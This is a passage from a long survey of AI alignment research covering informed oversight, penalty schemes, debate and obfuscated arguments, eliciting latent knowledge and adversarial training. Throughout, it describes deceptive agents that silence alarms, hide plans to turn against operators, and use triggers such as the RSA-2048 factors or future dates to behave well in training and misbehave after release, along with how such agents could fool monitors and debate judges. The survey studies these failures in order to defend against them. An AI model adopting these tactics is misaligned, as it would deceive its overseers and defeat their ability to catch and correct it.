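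Another commenter wanted to use what a system has learned without asking it to explain anything. A model trained on the overseer's past judgments might learn to predict what she would say, including her mistakes, or it might learn what she would want if she had all of the AI's knowledge and time to reflect. The data may fit both, so the commenter suggested considering many plausible models of her preferences and counting it against a plan if any of them rates the plan poorly.

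The commenter's example divides the overseer's judgments into 30 parts and trains a model on every possible selection of ten. If at most 20 judgments are wrong, at least ten parts contain no errors, so at least one model learns only from correct judgments and can veto a bad action. This takes 30,045,015 models, and the commenter did not claim that it was a good scheme. It protects against a few scattered mistakes, but if the overseer has never noticed that a certain configuration silences the alarm, the mistake is in every part of the data and no model vetoes the action.

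### Heavy penalties for offences that are rarely caught

In Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, the overseer needs only a check that catches each kind of offence with some probability above zero, however small. When the check catches an offence, the overseer imposes a penalty inversely proportional to that probability. Saunders quotes Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that punishments must become more severe as they become less certain.

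Suppose the agent writes an essay using a library of 1,000 books, and the overseer has time to compare it with one book chosen at random. If the agent copied from a single book, the chance of detection is p = 1/1,000. Let g = 1 be the reward for an essay that passes and P the penalty for one that fails. Copying has a negative expected reward if

(1 − p)g − pP < 0, or P > g(1 − p)/p = 999.

The penalty must therefore exceed 999, or 1,000 if the agent keeps its reward even when the overseer catches it. The threshold is lower if honest work also earns a reward. An agent that can earn 0.6 with an original essay will prefer to write one once the penalty exceeds 399.

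The required penalty grows quickly when the evidence is spread across several books. If the agent combined three books and the overseer can recognise this only by seeing all three together, a random choice of three books finds them once in about 166 million attempts. The penalty must then be about 166 million times the gain.

Saunders also assumes that the agent correctly understands how the rewards work, but an agent that learns only from experience may not. If the chance of detection is 1 in 1,000, the agent has a 37% chance of copying a thousand times without a penalty, and until it is penalized, it could conclude from its experience that copying is worthwhile.

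False alarms do more damage as the penalty rises. If an honest essay earns 1 but the check wrongly flags it with probability f, a penalty of 999 reduces its expected reward to 1 − 1,000f. With one false alarm in 10,000 honest essays, honest work is worth 0.9. With one in 1,000, it is worth 0, the same as copying. The check must therefore produce false alarms much less often than it catches copying, which is very hard to achieve for the three books.

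Saunders considered catching deceptions of any kind by showing the overseer random strings of text, a few of which would describe what the agent had done wrong. The overseer could ignore most of the strings as garbage, but Saunders noted that some might convince it that every safe action is forbidden. Such a string is an attack in Christiano's sense, so the scheme would also need an overseer that is hard to attack.

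An agent that is unsure whether it's breaking the rule becomes too cautious. In Saunders's example, it can write about Shakespeare or about an obscure blog post. An essay on Shakespeare might accidentally resemble 50 books in the library. The random check would then catch it one time in 20, and with a penalty of 999 the agent would lose about 50 on average. If an essay on the blog post resembled one book, the agent would lose about 1. The agent may choose the blog post even if an essay on Shakespeare would be much more valuable. It also has a reason to prefer actions that would be hard to detect if they broke the rule.

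Saunders corrects this by basing the penalty on the actual chance of catching each offence. The penalty for the Shakespeare essay would then be about 20, and its expected loss would be about 1, the same as for the blog post. The agent's expected loss would depend only on how likely it was to break the rule. But the actual chance is hard to calculate. A deliberately low estimate still deters known offences, but it leaves some of the excess caution in place.

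No penalty works if the chance of detection is zero, and a tiny chance may be no better in practice. If the agent computed its "random" string from a secret 100 bits long, an overseer guessing at random would expose it about once in 10³⁰ attempts. A penalty large enough to offset those odds could be specified, but no real training process would ever impose it.

Saunders suggested inspecting random parts of the agent's memory, since evidence of an offence might be visible there even if the action itself looks innocent. He also proposed stopping the agent at a random moment and checking whether it was planning to disable its off switch. This second check works only if the agent starts out safe and transparent and the overseer can detect any move away from that state. The overseer must therefore be able to read the agent's reasoning at least some of the time.

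Christiano wrote in *Prize for probable problems* that informed oversight might be impossible even if amplification works quite well, and that this was most likely when the overseer has to determine which behaviour would be catastrophic.

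## Whether amplification can give the overseer the agent's knowledge

Christiano hoped that amplification might solve informed oversight by itself. If the planner's team were large enough to work out everything the new agent knows, there would be no need to reward the agent for explanations or penalise it for offences that are rarely caught. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), he tried to define what such a team would have to achieve.

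### Ascription universality

The definition compares the beliefs of a question-answering system, such as the planner's team, with those of a simpler computation, such as the agent. An observer can find out what the team believes by asking it. But an agent that defends a network may never answer questions, or may answer them dishonestly, so the observer has to ascribe beliefs to it based on its behaviour.

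There are several ways to infer what an agent knows from its behavior. Someone who assumes that a chess program is trying to win can infer from its moves which positions it considers lost. If a program outputs 1 for a number and would have output 0 had the number been composite, an observer can conclude that the program knows the number is prime. Christiano required the team to be better informed than the agent under every reasonable method, but admitted that he could not say exactly which methods are reasonable.

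An overseer dominates an agent if someone who knows what the overseer believes has nothing further to learn from what the agent believes. Suppose a simple program predicts break-ins from the amount of traffic on a network. The overseer also knows whether a backup was running, which explains some of the traffic. These invented figures cover 100 busy nights:

| | Nights | Break-ins | Predictor's forecast | Overseer's forecast |
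|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup running | 50 | 2 | 20% | 4% |
| No backup | 50 | 18 | 20% | 36% |

An outsider who knows this record and hears both forecasts should adopt the overseer's and ignore the predictor's. In Christiano's notation, 𝔼 stands for the outsider's expectations, 𝔼¹ for the overseer's and 𝔼² for the predictor's. From the outsider's viewpoint, 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

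for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs. Here X could be 1 if there is a break-in and 0 if there is not, and Φ could be the fact that the overseer says 36% and the predictor says 20%. The outsider then expects X to be 0.36, which is also the overseer's estimate, so the two sides are equal. If the overseer and predictor swap roles, the left side is still 0.36 but the right side is 0.20, so the predictor does not dominate the overseer.

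Now suppose training has taught the predictor to recognise a faint pattern that precedes break-ins. One night the overseer estimates a 4% chance of a break-in and the predictor outputs 90%. An outsider who knows the predictor's record would put the chance well above 4%. The overseer no longer dominates the predictor, and an agent with the predictor's knowledge could exploit the gap.

No fixed overseer can dominate every computation, because computations can be arbitrarily sophisticated. Christiano therefore let the overseer, written A[C], depend on the computation C. The family A is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C, whichever reasonable method someone uses to ascribe beliefs to C. He wanted A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C. One target was that, for some constant k, an idealised HCH with a budget of kn would dominate one with a budget of n. If k were 10, a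 team with ten million steps would know everything that a team with one million steps could know.

If C designs a computer with a back door, and there is good reason to expect the back door to work, then a universal overseer A[C] knows about it. C could still succeed by luck, if it relied on an assumption that A[C] considered silly but that turned out to be true. Christiano thought this was acceptable, because universality would remove the reason for expecting C to succeed.

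Whether a system counts as universal also depends on whose viewpoint is used. A debate that Alice judges cannot be universal from Christiano's viewpoint unless he believes that she knows everything he knows. This makes universality hard to combine with security amplification. A person who sees only fragments of a task loses skills such as translation, so her team cannot be universal from the viewpoint of someone who still has them. Christiano considered evaluating the team from a similarly limited viewpoint, but then someone has to decide whether that viewpoint is good enough. A commenter saw no reason to trust such a viewpoint. Christiano replied that people should be fairly reassured to learn that they would expect good results from an AI if they knew little chemistry. He also thought a better definition would avoid the problem.

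### Knowledge held in a fitted model

Christiano worried most about computations that work without anyone having an argument for why they work. Training often produces these by searching for a program f that predicts past data well, then applying f to new cases. Since f has a good record, an outsider will expect its other conclusions to be accurate too, and the overseer has to match them.

HCH can easily match some programs of this kind. Suppose f deduces its predictions from a few rules, one of which is that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. HCH can calculate that the rules make the past data likely, conclude by Bayes' theorem that the rules are probably true, and make the same deductions as f.

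The task is harder if f holds its knowledge in a model of the world. Christiano imagined a program that simulates a room atom by atom, with Alice and Bob inside. HCH can confirm that the simulation predicts well and run it forward. But an observer might reasonably say the program has beliefs about Alice and Bob, and HCH would have only a list of atoms. HCH would have to search for what he called a bridging hypothesis, which relates the positions of atoms to facts about people. He hoped this search would not take much longer than finding the simulation, since a simulation that explains facts about people must already contain part of the correspondence.

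His last example uses reasoning that no person would use. The program forecasts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a table of numbers. Each row and column implicitly stands for an event, such as a rise in the market or a cut in interest rates, and the entry A(i, j) stands for the probability that events i and j both happen. The entries must satisfy certain constraints. For example, if the context implies that event i is certain, then A(i, j) must equal A(j, j). Among the tables that fit the constraints, the program chooses the one with the largest log-determinant and reads the forecast from one corner.

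HCH can easily learn that the corner entry is a good forecast. The other entries may contain accurate beliefs about interest rates, but HCH has to work out what each row means and whether to trust it. Christiano compared two explanations of the program's success. One is that maximising this quantity happens to give good forecasts. The other is that the rows stand for particular events, and the real world tends to have the statistical structure the program looks for. The second explains both the constraints and the forecasts, so a careful Bayesian reasoner might find it simpler and come to trust the whole table.

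Christiano called this discussion "pretty speculative" and had no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that covered it. It concerns an idealised team with perfect optimisation. A real team would need help from the trained network, for instance by sharing its weights or using interpretability tools to relate its thinking to its training data. He did not think any of his practical proposals was plausibly universal without additional mechanisms.

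### Whether HCH could match Ramanujan

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, raised a human version of the problem. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan was famous for sudden insights that nobody could explain. In one anecdote, he heard a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500 and the numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right. He answered with a continued fraction that solved the whole class of such puzzles.

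HCH could solve this puzzle without any insight, by searching the 451 possible streets for one where the two sums are equal. This happens when x² = n(n + 1)/2, and the search finds n = 288 and x = 204. But the question was about an AI theorem-prover that reasons as Ramanujan did, and HCH would need to know whatever the prover knew about its own remarks. Researchers were still finding unsuspected results in Ramanujan's brief remarks nearly a century after his death.

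One respondent guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the prover and then reason in the same way. HCH might be able to do this, but the number of steps needed could grow much faster than the size of the prover's computation. If reverse-engineering a computation of n steps took n² steps, a million-step prover would require a trillion steps, and no constant k would be enough.

Another reply argued that Ramanujan's thinking had something in common with that of other brilliant mathematicians, so a system that could imitate Fields Medal winners should be able to imitate him. That makes his abilities less mysterious, but it does not show that copies of an ordinary person could rebuild them by answering small questions, or how much work this would take.

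Wei Dai drew a more general conclusion from the idea of reverse engineering, which was that if the overseer understands everything the model does, and training changes the model in small steps, she is in effect programming it by hand. He suggested that ordinary programming might be more efficient. He later asked Christiano whether she needs to understand only enough to be sure that the model is not doing anything malign.

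Christiano's answer lay between these two. The overseer has to understand the facts the model knows, even those unrelated to harm, but not everything the model is doing. He gave the example of linear regression, which fits a simple formula to data. It probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, yet running it is much easier than choosing the formula by hand.

The overseer can also trust a process on its record, because she can use amplification to ask whether it has told the truth so far. Wei Dai objected that a process that tells the truth only where she can check it could have the same record. He suggested that this explanation might have a probability of almost 50%, which would be unsafe in a scheme that relies on many such judgments. Christiano asked where the 50% came from, and added that such a process would probably be catastrophic only if it was also trying to push the system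 off course.

He agreed that a good record is not enough if the process has its own goals and tells the truth to earn trust that it will later exploit. The overseer then has to know something that never appears in the output. This is the original problem of informed oversight, so the narrower requirement removes unnecessary work but does not solve the dangerous case.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

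To dominate an agent, the team has to carry out long chains of reasoning and be able to trust the result. Experiments on debate cast doubt on whether it can. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a scheme in which two AI systems argue about a question in short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The debaters can follow one disputed point down through an argument that is far too long for the person to read.

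*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports tests of this scheme with human debaters and judges. The debaters argued about physics problems, such as what happens to an iceberg or to a ball on a string. The judges had passed a test of attention and critical reasoning but failed at least one easy physics question, so they could not work out the answers themselves.

Barnes and Christiano found several tricks that dishonest debaters could use, and changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. With AI debaters, the opponent could question a saved copy of the system that made the statement. In the experiments with human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

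They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate. In formal logic, for example, a debater defending a false claim F can pick a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and assert both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody knows which. If the debater defends each in the same way, after ten rounds the argument has 1,024 steps, one of which is false. An honest opponent who knows that F is false can only say that each step has about a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random has about a 1% chance of finding the mistake.

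A long honest argument looks much the same, because each step holds up when checked and a dishonest opponent can say that there must be a mistake somewhere. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano published, about 30 steps made up less than half of each tree, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the right side.

As far as they could tell, dishonest debaters could build such arguments for every physics question in the study. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so the evidence consists of arguments that skilled people constructed, with no measure of how often the arguments deceive a judge. This evidence still undermines the earlier hope that an honest debater could always find the flaw in a false argument.

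A team built by amplification faces the same problem, even without an opponent. In a reply to a comment on the article, one of the researchers explained that the equivalent is dividing the task into questions the model does not know how to answer. When such a tree leads to a wrong verdict, the planner cannot always tell it from a sound tree that leads to a right one unless she expands the whole tree. Ought's judges had failed to notice missing evidence in short arguments, but here even a judge who checks every step she sees may never encounter the mistake.

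The result limits how far reasoning in small steps can extend the overseer's knowledge. Earlier proofs had suggested that debate could settle questions whose full arguments were exponentially long, but they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters' computing power is limited, people can essentially trust only conclusions that can be checked with the debaters' own resources. An expert can be justifiably 90% confident in many answers for which she could never write out an argument that can be checked this way, because her confidence rests on concepts and instincts learned from experience. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) similarly argues that a computation that is short when broken into steps an AI can judge may be impossibly long when broken into steps a person can judge.

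The faint pattern in the network traffic is an example. A debater can show that the pattern came before earlier break-ins, but may have no short argument for what it means tonight. Barnes and Christiano thought that supervising such decisions would require either restricting debaters to a class of arguments in which they can reliably find flaws, or finding a way to trust what a model has learned from data.

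### Honest reporters

Barnes and Christiano described the underlying aim as making models "honestly tell us everything they know". A model that recommends a plan because of some expected consequence should reveal that consequence.

The 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* focuses entirely on this problem. It studies how to train a reporter, a part of the system that answers questions about what the agent has already worked out, instead of having a team rediscover it. Suppose the owner asks whether an intruder is on the network. An honest reporter translates the agent's knowledge into an answer. But a reporter can instead learn to predict what the owner would believe from the evidence she can see.

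Both reporters give the same answers whenever the owner's beliefs are correct, so examples she has labelled correctly cannot distinguish them. They differ if the agent has silenced the alarm and knows that an intruder got in. The honest reporter then reports the intrusion, while the other reports a safe network because the owner would see no warning. If some of her labels are wrong, the second reporter fits them better than the honest one does.

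Amplification helps by letting the overseer label harder cases. A team might detect some silenced alarms, which would rule out a reporter that predicts the beliefs of an unaided person. But the reporter could learn to predict the team's beliefs instead, and the same ambiguity would return wherever the agent knows more than the team. The 2021 report therefore does not treat AI assistance as a complete solution. Gradient descent, the process that adjusts a network during training, may find knowledge more efficiently than people can through research, even with AI help. The agent would then know things the team does not, which ascription universality was supposed to rule out.

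### A debate with one prover and one estimator

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) takes the first of the two routes and looks for arguments in which hidden flaws are harmless. One debater, the prover, answers a question and divides the case for the answer into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to state how likely each subclaim is to be true, not find a flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability seems wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues from that subclaim until it reaches one that a person can judge.

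Suppose the prover gives ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. In the older kind of debate, the honest side would lose unless it found the false subclaim, but here it only has to be honest about its uncertainty.

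In the full protocol, the prover's reward in round k is

ρ⁻ᵏ × a × (z − p).

Here p is the estimator's earlier probability for the current claim, and a is +1 if the prover says p is too low, −1 if the prover says it is too high and 0 if the prover accepts it. To get z, the protocol samples true-or-false values for the new subclaims from the estimator's probabilities, then sets z to 1 if those values support the claim and 0 if they don't. The estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's. Since k counts down to zero, the scale of the rewards grows by a factor of ρ each round. In the last round z comes from a person's judgment, so an estimator that lies must eventually contradict either itself or the person.

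The number ρ measures how sensitive an argument is to small errors. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most ρε of changing. Suppose an argument concludes that most studies of a drug find it works, and two thirds of them do. Reversing that majority means overturning at least a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of its 100 steps to be correct, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can overturn the conclusion every time.

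Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results:

- If the prover can answer every question in her division of the problem, and the division is ρ-stable, then honesty earns her an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator, where d is the depth of the debate.
- For any prover, there is an estimator with only moderately more computing power that keeps her average reward to at most 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. This holds even if she uses unstable or obfuscated arguments.

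Together, the results imply that a prover who commits to her best strategy, knowing that the estimator will adapt to it, answers almost all questions correctly. Stability also reduces the number of debates needed for training. With ten subclaims per level and three levels, ordinary recursive debate with random checks would need about 1,000 debates to catch a single flaw. With stability, the number grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels, so it would be about 64 if ρ is 4.

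The estimator in the second result exists mathematically, but the procedure that constructs it cannot be run, because each step needs the correct answers. Whether ordinary training would find such an estimator is an empirical question. The computing power the estimator needs also includes a factor of 8^q, where q is the number of subclaims per level, and this factor is about a billion for ten subclaims. The guarantees hold on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. They also assume that the human judgments in the last round are correct, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors for future work.

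For informed oversight, the assumptions of the first result matter most. An agent may recognise a faint pattern but be unable to break down its reasons into steps it can answer, ending in steps a person can judge. Such an agent is not guaranteed to win by arguing for the truth, and neither is one whose only argument is long and fragile. The protocol then rejects the argument. This protects the network's owner from being misled, but she loses some competitiveness, as she would by refusing whatever she does not understand.

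The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities. Three newly credited co-authors found and fixed the mistake. The July 2026 version bounds the probability of error in each subclaim separately.

### First attempts at training

A month before that correction, Guan and Hou published *When Debate Fails* (2026), which reports what they describe as the first full test of the protocol with trained language models. The prover and estimator were versions of Meta's Llama with one, three or eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They debated questions about passages of several thousand words, and stronger models stood in for the human judge. The estimator trained in every round and the prover in every fifth round.

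Neither learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%. Its prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and the prover barely changed from its starting state. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted away from the original claim, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% even though it was given the passage.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn, and write that it is not merely a matter of scale. Their experiments cannot establish that. They list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among the likely causes, and a prover that hardly changes gives little information about the strategy it would eventually learn. They also say the results do not refute the protocol, and they did not measure obfuscation. The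 experiment does show that the models must already be able to divide a question sensibly and estimate probabilities before the incentives can work.

Other forms of debate have had more success. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers trained models on mathematics problems with rewards from an AI judge. When a single model trained against the judge, its reward kept rising while its true accuracy peaked early and then fell. Training with debate reduced this effect. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (updated in June 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used code, logic and mathematics tasks to compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI advises the judge without an opponent. Debate helped only if the weak judge was above a certain level of ability. This suggests that in amplification the overseer needs some competence of her own before a second agent can help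 her learn what the first one knows.

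## Training for acceptable behaviour in the worst case

Even an overseer who knows everything the agent knows can score only what the agent does in training. Suppose the planner's team scores a million verdicts from 0 to 1, and the agent does perfect work on all but one, where it knowingly recommends a network that will ruin the city. Its average score is 0.999999. If the team checked only ten thousand of the verdicts at random, it would have a 1% chance of finding the bad one. If the agent handles ten million similar proposals after its release, it will recommend about ten ruinous networks.

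A heavier penalty doesn't solve this, because training can only penalise failures that happen during training. The failure may also become more common later. Suppose a certain ticketing system triggers it, and that system appears in one training proposal in a million but is standard five years later. The failure rate during training would then no longer predict the rate in use. Christiano wrote in February 2018 that powerful systems could quickly do irreversible damage, so good average performance was not enough. He considered this difficulty one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with familiar machine-learning methods might be impossible.

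### Malign and benign failures

Christiano thought that eliminating all of what he called benign failures was neither necessary nor possible. These failures don't consistently push the world towards some other goal. For example, an agent that has never seen a cable car may give erratic advice about one, and an attacker may exploit its confusion. Benign failures resemble security holes in ordinary software and, like human incompetence, can be very dangerous when the stakes are high.

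In a malign failure, the agent stays competent but works towards a goal nobody intended. It might understand the tram proposal perfectly and recommend a signalling system because the agent could later take control of that system. Christiano thought malign failures were less likely than benign ones and might be avoidable even in the worst case. No agent can give good advice every time, but it can always avoid sabotage by doing nothing.

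Evan Hubinger studied the problem at OpenAI with guidance from Christiano. His *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) adopts Christiano's two conditions for "acceptable" behaviour. The first is that an agent that always behaves acceptably and earns a high average reward should be good enough. The second is that requiring acceptable behaviour, which allows honest mistakes, should not make a hard task much harder.

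The two kinds of failure can be hard to separate. A slightly wrong prediction of what the planner wants is a benign error, but a system that searches for the best way to satisfy that prediction will work competently against her, like the group of copies that pursued a fixed description of its user's values. Christiano hoped that aiming for corrigible behaviour instead would keep the two kinds separate, but he called this hope highly speculative.

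Rohin Shah, commenting on Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2019), was not sure that avoiding catastrophes had to be an explicit aim, since even a corrigible agent of low ability would know enough to avoid them in practice. This is plausible if the agent is corrigible on every input, but the agent in the opening example is not corrigible on one input in a million, and neither its average score nor a random check would reveal this.

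### Searching for failures

In adversarial training, a second system, the adversary, searches for inputs on which the agent behaves unacceptably. The overseer judges what the adversary finds, and must be well enough informed to recognise a malign action. The agent then trains on the confirmed cases. When the adversary can't find any more, the trainers hope that none are left.

Christiano gave a simple example of why this hope may fail. Suppose it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find the Nth failure. The 16th then takes 65,536 seconds, or about 18 hours. With a thousand times as much computing power, the adversary can find about ten more failures in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. With a million times as much, it can find about twenty more. The world is far more complex than any training procedure, so it will eventually produce failures that the adversary could not.

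Extra speed therefore helps very little unless the search itself becomes easier. Christiano listed several ways to make it easier:

- Amplify the adversary, so that a team of copies does the searching.
- Simplify the agent's inputs, so that an artificial situation is harder to tell from a real one.
- Give the adversary tools for reading the agent's internal workings.
- Count it as a success if the adversary makes the agent think in a way that would lead to catastrophe in some other situation.
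- Let the adversary alter part of the agent's internal computation directly.

In the last method, the adversary must have enough control to cause any failure that could arise naturally, but not complete control, because then it could make any agent fail. Christiano also noted that adversarial training might take a very long time or never settle down, though he thought these problems were less likely to be fatal.

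### Proving that there are none

Verification tries to prove that no input makes the system behave badly. The most direct proof lists the system's response to every input, but for inputs of only 100 bits the list has about 10³⁰ entries. Practical methods shorten the proof by checking a larger but simpler set of possibilities that includes all the real ones.

For example, suppose a tiny network takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs x − x/2. Its output never exceeds 0.5. A checker can treat the two terms as independent, with the first as large as 1 and the second as small as 0. This shows that the output is at most 1, without testing any inputs. That bound proves the network safe if only outputs above 2 are dangerous. If outputs above 0.8 are dangerous, the bound is too loose to prove safety, although the network is still safe. Christiano therefore wanted to verify easy properties that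 a system satisfies by a wide margin, and to train systems in ways that make such proofs easier.

These calculations are very hard for large networks. A more basic difficulty is that nobody can write down a formula for "working against its operators". Christiano thought this looked like the more serious obstacle and suggested three ways around it.

The checker could use a learned model of the overseer as its specification. That model would have to be trustworthy, but it could be very slow, because the agent would not need it after training. Verification would then make it possible to use a slow, reliable model to train a fast, reliable one.

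Amplification could extend this method over many rounds. If the designers have a trusted model of the planner's team in the first round, they can verify the first agent against it. The planner and copies of that agent then form a trusted team for verifying the next agent, and so on. The designers still need a way to get the first model. Christiano suggested restricting it to a narrow range of questions, using a weaker model that is easier to check, or replacing the person with a small explicit core of reasoning.

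Christiano's third suggestion needs no specification. The tiny network's checker allowed combinations of values that no real input could produce. Similarly, an adversary could search a set of attacks enlarged to include ones that could not really occur, using a catastrophe detector that also covers them. If the adversary found no catastrophe, this would be a statistical argument for safety, not a conventional proof. He considered none of the three suggestions satisfactory on its own.

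### Looking inside the agent

Transparency tools could show why an agent behaves well. Christiano imagined that human evolution was part of an alien project to train mathematicians. The aliens give some people mathematical problems, and these people always solve them faithfully, especially after several generations of selection have removed everyone who didn't. If the aliens could look inside these people's heads, they might learn that the people cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they saw a way to escape.

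Christiano thought transparency was much more promising for malign failures than for benign ones. A malign failure requires intelligent behaviour, and training makes a part of the model intelligent only if that part does something useful during training. The reasoning behind the failure should therefore already be active on ordinary inputs, where the overseer can study it, even though it leads to harm only under other conditions. One reader took this to mean that an agent cannot act intelligently in unfamiliar situations. Christiano replied that he meant only that training has no other way to produce intelligence.

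A participant in a later discussion described how this could still fail. An agent might spend 99% of its thinking on doing what a corrigible agent would do and 1% on working out whether and how to turn against its operators. There are so many ways to hide that 1% that the overseer might need a complete understanding of the agent's thinking, which the participant did not expect current tools to provide. Even if malign reasoning must be active during training, as the argument holds, it may still be hard to find.

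Christiano also worried about how trainers would respond to discovering a failure. They could create examples of it and train the agent on them, as in adversarial training, but after many repetitions this might eliminate only the failures people can understand. He thought a team with any doubts about its methods should treat one potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

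The three techniques can support one another. Transparency gives the adversary clues about where to search, verification can widen the range of attacks the adversary considers, and adversarial training can be used to correct the problems the other two reveal. Christiano believed the techniques were much more likely to work if the overseer was significantly smarter than the agent, and he hoped amplification would provide such an overseer. He thought earlier researchers had been so pessimistic partly because they imagined people checking a system smarter than themselves.

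### Extra safety without a guarantee

A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum thought all three techniques would eliminate some failures but saw little reason to expect a strong argument that none remained. With enough extra information, an adversary might find every type of failure, but it would be very hard to know that it had. Nobody could be sure that transparency tools showed everything in a form people could understand. Verification could perhaps carry a guarantee from one model to the next, but this would take a lot of resources, because most methods assume unlimited fast access to the specification, and here the specification is an overseer that is slow and resource-intensive to consult.

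Christiano replied that if a specification takes somewhat more computation than the model, verification should take only somewhat more computation. The commenter then explained that the main problem was the number of queries, since a worst-case guarantee might take orders of magnitude more queries than training, and that ratio would grow as the environment became more complex.

Christiano was not sure that this was true in general. Verifying the required property might add little to the effort of training if the property is easy to satisfy and the task is hard enough to take up almost all of the model's capacity. A property is easy to satisfy in this sense if an untrained, random model already has it, or if every model has a close neighbour that does. For example, a random network never plots to disable its alarms, because it is unable to plot, but making a network good at defending a company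 takes a great deal of training.

The commenter agreed that the number of queries needed was therefore not a clear obstruction. This is a limited concession, since showing that verification might take a manageable number of queries does not provide a way to do it, and the two did not settle how the checker would recognise the easy property.

### Triggers that nobody can produce in advance

An adversary cannot find some failures however long it searches. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody knew when Hubinger wrote. Following an example of Christiano's, he imagined a deceptive agent that behaves well in training so that it can pursue another goal later. It misbehaves only when its input contains the two primes. The agent can check a proposed pair with one multiplication, but the adversary cannot create the input without factoring RSA-2048. If somebody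 eventually publishes the primes, the agent will see them after its release and misbehave.

Any condition that is easy to recognise but hard to produce would also work. An agent that learned from text on the web could look for a date later than anything in its training data. An adversary can write a false date, but it may struggle to invent news that makes the date convincing.

An agent that cannot distinguish training from deployment is much less dangerous. Suppose that it misbehaves with the same unknown probability at every decision, and that it gets through m training decisions without misbehaving. If every value of the probability was equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in n decisions after release is

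n / (m + n + 1).

After a million clean decisions in training, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.1% over a thousand further decisions and about 91% over ten million. The agent gains almost nothing by misbehaving at random. If it makes m decisions in training and n after release, and misbehaves at the rate that maximises its chance of surviving training and then striking at least once, its chance of striking after release, given that it survived training, is n/(m + n). So the calculation is reassuring only if the agent makes far fewer decisions after release than in training, or if serious harm takes several failures. It also requires that the agent find no difference between the two settings, and a deceptive agent has a strong incentive to look for one.

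Christiano proposed handling triggers like RSA-2048 by relaxing the adversary's task. The adversary describes a situation, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048", without having to construct the input, and the overseer judges how the agent would behave in that situation. Hubinger calls the description a pseudo-input. Christiano had to restrict the descriptions, because no agent could be expected to pass a test such as "an input that would make you want to kill everyone".

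Hubinger replaced the restriction with probabilities. If s is a described situation, the chance of unacceptable behaviour after release is approximately

max over s of P(s) × P(unacceptable behaviour given s).

The product for any one situation s cannot exceed the true probability of misbehaviour, and it equals that probability if s covers every case in which the agent would misbehave. Suppose the factors of RSA-2048 have a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing, and the agent would then misbehave half the time. The product is 1 in 2,000, and the agent's penalty is based on that probability. An input that would corrupt any agent but has a one in a trillion chance of appearing adds almost nothing to the penalty.

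This makes the adversary's job easy, since it may even submit "an input on which the agent misbehaves" as its description. The only hard part left is estimating the probabilities, which Hubinger assigned to an amplified version of the agent. The amplified agent cannot test the agent on the factors either, but it only has to consider conditions that the agent could check for. Since it consists of copies of the agent, it should know which conditions those are.

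He listed further cases the estimator would have to handle. An agent might be harmless now but become deceptive once it had more time to think or learned more about its situation. It might be safe itself but run an internal learning process that produced something unsafe. Or, having learned to predict what the overseer considers unacceptable, it might misbehave only where it expected her not to notice.

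In Hubinger's defence, the estimator penalises an agent for failures it cannot rule out, so an agent that it cannot understand is penalised even without proof that the agent is dangerous. To pass, an agent has to be understandable enough for the estimator to confirm that it is acceptable. Hubinger considered the most critical condition of the scheme to be that such an agent exists, is competitive and is not too hard to find. Designers could try to meet this condition by inspecting the trained agent, rewarding it for being understandable, or building it from parts with separate functions. He saw little chance of success without some such method.

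### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, tested ordinary adversarial training on a project that Christiano had proposed. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had a language model continue stories by one sentence, and counted any sentence that introduced or worsened a physical injury as a catastrophe. They chose injuries as an arbitrary example of something people can recognise but nobody can define in a formula. A second, smaller model classified each proposed sentence, and the system kept generating sentences until the classifier accepted one.

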